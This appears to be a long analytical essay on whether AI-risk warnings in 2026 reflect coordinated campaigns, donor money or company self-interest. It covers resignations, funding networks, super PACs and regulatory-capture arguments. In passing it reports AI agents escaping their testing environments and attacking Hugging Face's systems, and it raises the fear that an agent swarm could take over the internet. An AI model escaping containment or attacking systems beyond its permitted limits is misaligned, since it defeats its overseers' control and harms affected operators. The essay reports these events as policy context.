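In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said that he left after four months and that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. Critics attacked him over the length of his stay. The journalist Kat Tenbarge cited a report that he had been there for only about six weeks, but allowed that it might have been a few months. Either way, he left before any of his shares vested. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had generally done so after years of work, and so presumably after their stock had vested.

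Coxon's decision to leave early and give up the shares is stronger evidence against a financial motive than against planning. ContentGrip observes that the sacrifice made it harder to dismiss him by pointing to his motives, and a publicist would have seen the same advantage. Someone who wanted both the shares and an audience could have waited until November, but the midterm elections would have been over or nearly over by then. Anyone who believes the resignation was timed for the election can therefore explain the sacrifice too. Nobody has produced evidence that Coxon considered the election at all.

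### The same warning, a hundred times the audience

Coxon's thread drew about 19 times as many views as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post, and more than 100 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's from February 2026. The Sharma counts are nearly equivalent in timing, because both cover roughly the first two days after posting.

Leike's post was milder than Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls them nearly identical. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism of how one company was run. Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it could kill them within a few years. Lambert says that fear is the simplest story and the one people can't look away from, and that surely explains some of the difference in how far the posts spread. But Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" spread far less than Coxon's, and it wasn't much milder.

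The July statement on pacing the frontier was probably the best-organized warning, since two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, openly helped to organize it. Yet neither it nor any other earlier statement or resignation drew as strong a political response as this little-known researcher's resignation. This suggests that planning does not explain the response.

Lambert thinks, however, that by September the audience had become more receptive than it was to earlier warnings, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI had announced a breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lichtenberg also cites growing opposition to data centers. Coxon's warning had immediate support from inside Anthropic, too. Besides Hubinger and Marks, the safety researcher Joe Benton supported it, calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

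The earlier flops can't rule out a campaign because, as a supporter of Sacks could argue, a campaign doesn't need every attempt to work. If a network of advocates puts out a new warning every few months, most will fail but one may eventually catch on. Coxon and perhaps a publicist could choose the day, the newspaper and the interviews, but nobody could have counted on 115 million views.

In late October a student newspaper, the Stanford Review, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which argues that effective altruists made a longer-running "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang's account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped their testing environments. Two members of Congress introduced AI bills two days later, and the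 statement on pacing followed on 28 July. Wang then traces the careers of the people who helped organize the statement. Page Hedley of Guidelight, for example, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016.

These ties are real and show how people could have coordinated. But the alleged plan depended on an accident at OpenAI that no effective altruist is accused of causing. Wang writes that the network was able to "instrumentalize" the incident, the statement and Coxon's resignation, though a group can exploit an event without planning it. Advocates who had long wanted a slowdown would naturally use a frightening incident to argue for one. That fits Lambert's word "opportunistic" better than Wang's "premeditated".

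### Was there a single organizer?

People who suspect a campaign disagree about who ran it. Goertzel blames effective altruists. Wang does too, but also emphasizes Anthropic's political donations. Andy Kessler, a Wall Street Journal columnist, says the effective altruism movement is placing journalists in newsrooms to spread fear of AI (Kessler (2026), in *‘Effective Altruism’ Is Another Term for Media Bias*). His charge would be relevant to Coxon if one of those journalists had arranged or written the exclusive in the Journal, but his general complaint about newsrooms doesn't show that one did.

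Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, rejects the extinction warnings and describes "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Like Sacks, she thinks there is a panic and that someone benefits from it, but Sacks invests in AI companies, while Tenbarge is attacking billionaires who profit from AI fears. They could both be right that somebody benefits, but Coxon's popularity can't show which of them has the right culprit, since it would look the same in either case.

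Anthropic seems an especially unlikely organizer of such a campaign. Coxon accused it of acting irresponsibly, and ContentGrip's article presents the episode as the company losing control of its safety story. Amodei used the episode to call for a slower pace four days later, but that doesn't show that he arranged the resignation.

The people warning about AI also want different things. Goertzel distinguishes the usual effective altruist position, which favors slowing down and funding alignment research, from the harder line of MIRI and the protest group PauseAI, which want to stop AI development indefinitely. Someone who thinks careful labs can solve alignment has a reason to work at one, as 80,000 Hours has long recommended, while someone who thinks they can't solve it in time has a reason to leave. Coxon had asked his former colleagues to consider whether they should stay. Lambert, who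 belongs to neither camp, wants more transparency and wants labs punished when they break the law. He fears that talk of extinction will discredit concern about more ordinary dangers.

In November the divisions reached Anthropic itself, when critics published a "MisAnthropic Statement" against the company's claims about safety. A single organizer trying to get Anthropic and the advocacy groups to work together would probably not have wanted this. But Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported that some groups had been afraid to sign. This is some evidence of central control, because if the groups feared losing grants or access to the company, donors or Anthropic had some power over what they would say in public. Pressure to stay quiet about Anthropic would not show that anyone organized Coxon's resignation, however, and the statement was published anyway.

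## Who pays for AI-safety advocacy, and who pays for its opponents?

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of effective altruist donors. He argued that their "propaganda money" had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Roytburg reports that Sacks cited a tally of the network's funding and polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polls are weak evidence for his claim because the two countries differ in many ways besides their AI charities, including their press and economies. The funding is real, but much of it pays for research and training. Sacks's allies also have plenty of money, and some of it is harder to trace.

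### Where the billion comes from

Sacks took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. The count began with *2023*, a December 2023 Techdirt essay in which Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars in effective altruist funding since 2014 for work on existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna founded, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Smaller contributors included the Future Fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in 2022. Weiss-Blatt left out grants for nearer-term problems such as job losses, privacy and disinformation.

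Weiss-Blatt pointed out in a later post on X that neither the original tally of $500 million nor a second one of $883 million included $665 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Adding it brings the totals to nearly $1.2 billion and about $1.5 billion. The post's text survives in *Test Information Space*, a collection of saved links.

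That item makes up 57% of the smaller total and 43% of the larger. It matches the reported value of the cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute in 2021. The original half billion was money that funders had granted to the field, whereas the institute could keep Buterin's gift and spend it over many years. To find out how much had gone into shaping opinion by 2025, Sacks would need to know how much the institute had spent.

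But a billion dollars may be too low for the field as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate of what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, so the total since 2014 could easily have exceeded a billion by November 2025 even without Buterin's gift.

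### What the grants buy

Most of the grants that Coefficient describes went to research and training. It supported Cybench, a test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. It paid for work on chip and model security at the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security. It also funds scholarships, and courses that have trained more than 4,500 people. Coefficient chose these examples to attract other donors, so they don't show how it divides its whole budget.

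One of its biggest recent grants went to Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their controls. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the grant at $36,566,000. Eight months after the grant, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyze the attack on Hugging Face, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI presumably valued Redwood's technical work, since it had little reason to let a propaganda outfit investigate its worst accident.

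lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that public argument is only a small part of the work needed. Most concrete progress, in this account, comes from dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes". That counts against a mass propaganda campaign, but Sacks might not find it reassuring. One of the examples is export controls on chips, which the government loosened while he was AI czar, and quiet work on policy can matter more than advertising.

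Some of the money does pay for persuasion. Kessler's complaint about effective altruists in newsrooms has a basis. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Readers of these reporters' articles can't tell who pays the salaries unless the outlet discloses it, and disclosure matters more for those articles than for a cybersecurity test.

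Safety groups have also started paying people who make online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley that required 60% of its fellows' output to be about AI's impact on society. The fellowship set a topic but not a conclusion, so a video about automation at work would have qualified, though this is still close to a grant with a required message. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show. Green said afterwards that he leaned toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which suggests that the sponsorship did not buy his opinion.

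These video programs are new. The Future of Life Institute started its program for media creators only in 2025. For most of the previous decade, the donors had tried to persuade universities, think tanks and governments, so most of the billion that Sacks blamed for public opinion had gone to work that the public never saw.

### Public grants and a few big donors

Weiss-Blatt built the original count from public data, mainly the funders' own websites and portals that list their grants, so the network isn't very well hidden.

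Sacks's claim is better supported on how few donors there are. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had supplied more than 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organized a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one". Coefficient Giving itself acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money. It wants more funders, partly to correct its own blind spots and partly because policy groups do better with donors who suit their politics, such as identifiably conservative donors for a conservative group.

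A suspicious reader could take this as advice on making one network look like several, though Coefficient published it openly. Coefficient also says it advises more than 20 individual donors, whom it doesn't name there. If those donors mostly follow its recommendations, counting funders will overstate how many independent judgments led to the grants.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but "poses some unprecedented risks", and that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He also said most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not extinction. If he is right, donors who tried to make the public fear extinction mostly failed.

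### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and was an observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz said, adding that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

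The failure to name the nonprofit is a real gap in disclosure, because outsiders can't tell whether gains on Anthropic's shares will pay for more AI advocacy. Some AI profits will go to other causes. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced a pledge that would use some of those investments to pay for mosquito nets, though the Anthropic stake may not be among them.

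The investment can't explain why Moskovitz's organization, Coefficient Giving, first worried about AI. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger dates the organization's interest to about ten years ago, when the subject "seemed a lot weirder" and Anthropic didn't yet exist. He also rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities.

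Wealth from Anthropic could soon matter more than Moskovitz's. When the company went public in November 2026, the shares its seven co-founders had promised to give away, 80% of their holdings, were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If they gave 1% of that to AI safety, it would match Weiss-Blatt's lower figure for the whole "Doomer Industrial Complex." The Next Web warns that the budget for checking AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Grantees might also hesitate to criticize the company that made their donors rich.

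### The industry's super PACs

The largest political spender on the other side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates. The network launched in August 2025, promising to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Fortune (2025) noted that The Wall Street Journal expected the network's positions to mostly match Sacks's.

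Super PACs have to name their donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $12.5 million each, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also major donors. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the network had received $50.8 million by the end of 2025. The network claimed a total of over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges or money given to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

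Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), which covered the group's launch. According to NOTUS, nonprofits of this kind can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI and, if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", need only report their total income to the tax authorities once a year. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticizes a New York Post article about a later estimate of "doomer" money, $5.9 billion, for quoting the head of Build American AI without mentioning who funds the group.

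Sacks has publicly backed another such nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, saying it would "play a critical role" in advancing Trump's agenda. The group claimed to have $100 million and planned to score lawmakers on their loyalty to that agenda, but almost three months after its launch it had done little in public. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* says that Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it, though The Inquirer described it as Sacks's "own AI super PAC".

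The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that two super PACs affiliated with Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission, had sent more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If the complaint is right, voters can see who gave the money but not who received most of it.

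*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 of the industry-funded online ad campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither line mentions AI. Ads like these hide their purpose more than Coefficient's published grants do. Still, all kinds of campaign groups advertise on whatever issues win votes, and anyone can look up the super PACs' donors.

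### Anthropic's political money

A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of election filings, reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group with $40 million for other advocacy can save its remaining funds for candidates.

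Amodei personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). News outlets disagree on whether Anthropic's staff gave $1.26 million or $2.2 million in all, according to *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that compares coverage. Anthropic's people don't all give to the same side. Tom Brown, a co-founder, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) connects that donation to the company's efforts to improve relations with the Trump administration.

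The companies also lobby directly. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. OpenAI spent more in 2024 than Anthropic did in the first half of 2025.

For the general election, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats more of the Intercept's figures, and Citation Needed tracks the separate affiliates. Some amounts in the table overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. All the amounts come from election or lobbying filings except Anthropic's $40 million, which the company announced.

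| Who paid | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors to Leading the Future's network | $50.8 million | To end of 2025 | Electing supporters of lighter AI rules | Bloomberg Government |
| Leading the Future and Public First, combined | $50.7 million | 2026 primaries | Ads for and against candidates | Sledge |
| Leading the Future's network | $7.4 million, with $34 million left | To late October 2026 | General-election races | Bot Mutiny |
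| American Mission (Leading the Future) | $16.3 million | 2026 election cycle | Backing pro-AI Republicans | Citation Needed |
| Building the Future (Leading the Future) | $2.5 million | From mid-October 2026 | Promoting data centers | Citation Needed |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Advocacy for AI regulation | Reuters |
| Dario Amodei, to a Public First super PAC | $1 million | Reported July 2026 | Electing supporters of AI safeguards | Baeza Garcia |
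| Anthropic | $910,000 | Second quarter of 2025 | Federal lobbying | Gizmodo |

The two networks spent $21.3 million of their primary money on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI. He lost, but told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

These sums are modest by the standards of American elections. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counts $777.4 million of outside spending in the year's congressional primaries, of which the two AI networks' share would be about 6.5%. In the general election, one cryptocurrency super PAC spent $72.5 million, nearly ten times what Leading the Future had spent by late October. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance observers thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Most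 of the Republicans the AI groups backed lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

### Sacks's investments

Weeks after Sacks accused the doomers' donors, the New York Times published a review of his own investments, including hundreds in companies tied to AI. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in digital assets, of which $85 million was attributable to him.

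Critics point to two deals. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated an agreement that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips, including Nvidia's. The Revolving Door Project says he held an investment in the company that manufactures chips for Nvidia. Two months later Craft led a $22 million funding round for Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. In its announcement, Vultron mentioned that "White House AI adviser David Sacks" had co-founded Craft.

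Sacks denied wrongdoing and accused the Times of moving to a new allegation whenever he disproved one. In a letter to the paper, summarized in TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*, his lawyers argued that Congress created the status of special government employee to bring in people from private industry. They said that selling his assets had cost him money, and that he had given up any podcast revenue connected to AI or cryptocurrency companies. They also complained that the paper had played down similar conflicts among Democrats' advisers.

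Gizmodo (2025) reported that Andreessen and Altman publicly defended Sacks. The investor Gavin Baker argued that America can't lead in AI unless its AI investors do well. Dan Primack, an Axios business reporter who doesn't invest in AI for a living, made a better case. He called the story a "nothingburger" because Sacks's positions matched what he had always believed, and because almost any active venture capitalist owns something that AI policy affects. Gizmodo replied that the job didn't have to go to a venture capitalist.

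Primack's argument is a good defense of Sacks's sincerity, but conflict-of-interest rules apply to sincere officials too, because the public can't check an official's motives and shouldn't have to rely on them.

Sacks's current financial stake is not publicly known. By July 2026 Craft had left the cryptocurrency company BitGo but still had AI and defense investments, according to the Revolving Door Project. Craft's holdings don't show how large Sacks's personal share is, and members of federal advisory councils normally file their financial disclosures confidentially.

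### Money and belief

Funders look for people who already agree with them, so a grant is poor evidence that money shaped the recipient's opinion. Better evidence would be a recipient who changed position after getting the money, or lost it after speaking out. Hendrycks's report that some groups were afraid to sign the statement against Anthropic suggests that fear of losing funding may have kept them quiet, but nobody has produced comparable evidence that people believe in AI risk because donors paid them to. The same reasoning applies to Sacks if Primack is right that he held his views all along.

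Money can buy a larger audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The payment did not affect whether the warning was true.

People without rich backers are at a disadvantage in such a contest. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the large amount of money going to the two camps had polarized the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

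## Do AI companies profit from warning about their own products?

A company might gain from calling its own product dangerous if the warnings lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or if they make the product sound so powerful that investors pay more for the company's shares. Sacks has mostly accused Anthropic of the first. The accusation is fairly weak when applied to the safety laws Anthropic has supported, because many of them exempt small firms. It is stronger when applied to a joint slowdown, which could protect the leading companies from competition with one another.

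### How rules can help the firms they bind

Much of the cost of regulation is the same for a large firm as for a small one. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes about as many experts whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, and firms of any size need someone to read the new law. A rule can therefore hurt small firms so much that a large one benefits, even after paying to comply. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established industries often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out.

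The table shows three invented developers under an invented law that costs each of them $10 million a year.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law exempts firms below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Medium | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Small | $20 million | 50% | Nothing |

The large developer still loses $10 million. Suppose it keeps half of every extra dollar of revenue as profit. If the law ruins the small developer and all its customers switch to the large one, the large one gains $20 million in sales and $10 million in profit, which only offsets its loss. At least two such rivals must fail before it has a selfish reason to want the law. The exemption removes that reason, because only the small developers are spared the expense. The medium developer is still at a disadvantage, with a burden about 33 times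 as heavy as the large one's.

### Sacks's case against Anthropic

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs its policy work, replied that the company had revised its views on regulation through its work with startups and wanted a federal standard. Gizmodo saw little evidence that Anthropic was single-handedly responsible for the state laws Sacks had complained about. Anthropic had backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, only after opposing a similar bill the year before. OpenAI said it was "pleased" with SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction.

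OpenAI's and Meta's approval of SB 53 doesn't clear Anthropic, since they are large developers too and would also benefit from a law that hurt small ones. The law's thresholds are better evidence. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that sells an app built on another company's model is normally far below both thresholds.

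In July 2026 Sacks defended open models, whose makers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and adapt them. Some critics wanted to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. Sacks said this would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem" and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that two American startups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

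This is a better example of capture than SB 53, because the startups would lose something specific, a free model to build on, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But the dispute is about intellectual property, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe serve the same purpose.

By August, Sacks was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. On Sacks's podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei himself hadn't directly addressed it.

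Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). He said many of the rules Anthropic had favored exempted firms with low revenue or small training budgets, or covered only cutting-edge models. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, also notes that Amodei often says rules should exempt companies that aren't working at the frontier. He accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributes this to the cost of computing.

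### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws like SB 53, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 it asked for much stricter rules. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these would have been premature in 2023 or 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He thought Mythos, the model whose hacking ability Sacks compared to a cyber weapon, had since shown that the dangers were real.

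Under the June proposal, independent testers would examine every model above a certain threshold of computing power. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these four areas, and Amodei wanted protections against political favoritism.

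The essay's outline gives no figure for the threshold, and what the law measures matters as much as the figure. A threshold based on revenue would exempt a new company that has raised billions of dollars to train a frontier model but hasn't sold anything yet. A threshold based on computing power would cover it, and Anthropic has more to fear from such a company than from a small app developer. As chips get cheaper, a fixed computing threshold will also cover more firms every year.

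Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse an unsafe release, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. A careful regulator would therefore have to be stricter with open models before release, which would suit a company that sells closed ones. This doesn't show that Anthropic designed the proposal to hurt its rivals. Computing power is a reasonable measure for a safety law, since a model can be dangerous before it earns any money.

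Amodei cites the Federal Aviation Administration as his example of a good regulator, and Kahn answers the DMV remark by pointing out that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Flying has become very safe, but two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large airliners. The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An exemption for small firms wouldn't prevent that kind of capture, in which the regulator relies too heavily on the company it is supposed to check.

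In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he wanted to slow the technology down as well as test it, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability, but he didn't propose halting training.

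The only part of his plan that Anthropic could carry out alone was giving outside evaluators employee-like access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes this access as permanent. Limits on the rate of progress would need an agreement among AI companies in democratic countries.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase supports Sacks's case, because if every leading company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Smaller developers would have a chance to catch up if they were exempt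 from the limits.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites Reuters as reporting a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days.

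*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks complained in September that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability. Amodei's November essay rejects that idea, saying that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company trying to profit from regulation would normally want government approval to stop lawsuits, because that is when approval is worth most to it.

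Amodei would still hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. European law will be tougher from 9 December 2026, when it starts to treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. People harmed by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless.

He also wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws. This is harder to reconcile with helping startups, which might have to follow a different law in every state. Sacks could fairly call complying with those laws a fixed cost, unless the states also exempted small firms.

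### Why don't the companies just stop?

Sacks made his best argument in September, when he said companies worried about superintelligence should agree not to build it and ask for nothing in return. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having hidden motives. If a company lobbies for rules while building a model it thinks might kill everyone, people will reasonably wonder why it wants them.

The usual reply is that labs fear less careful rivals, as Coxon and Marks described. Suppose two labs would both prefer to slow down together because they think it would make the world safer, but each thinks slowing down alone is the worst outcome. Each will keep going as long as it expects the other to. This can happen even if both labs are honest about the danger.

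Amodei also stays in the race because he believes a successful company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

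But Amodei also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. As Mowshowitz points out, this weakens the case for being in front. Mowshowitz considers the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a race towards it doesn't justify a faster race towards superintelligence. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. For now he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first.

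A joint slowdown would solve the two labs' problem, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's rule against members bidding against each other on price. The association had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept safety as an excuse for avoiding competition.

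Sacks told the companies to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", in a post that supplied the subtitle of The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his advice to "agree" not to build superintelligence, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. He may have meant only that each company should decide for itself, which would be legal.

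The companies had a real legal problem. Within eight days of Amodei's September essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The lawsuit may fail if the plaintiffs can't prove there was an agreement, but it still gives a company's lawyers a good reason to keep its executives from discussing pace with their rivals.

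OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training on their own. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In his November essay, Amodei said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

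The delay shows that Sacks is partly right, because a leading lab slowed down without a law or a waiver. It also shows how little a lab may be willing to do alone. Anthropic promised to delay for only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. Someone who suspects Anthropic of posturing can call this hypocrisy, but one would also expect it from a company that would accept a long delay only if its rivals had to as well.

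### Does alarm raise a company's value?

Warning that a technology could end civilization implies that it is very powerful, which may make investors want to own some of it. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "it is called 'existential risk'". Quartz, more mildly, read an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

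Anthropic's share price offers some support for the claim that AI companies profit from their warnings. The shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 in the week before the November essay. On the morning it came out, they rose about 8%, to $98.85, according to Parekh. Investors evidently weren't frightened by the idea of a legal speed limit. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay was also fairly reassuring. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and the investors who bought shares that morning may have liked that reassurance more than the warning.

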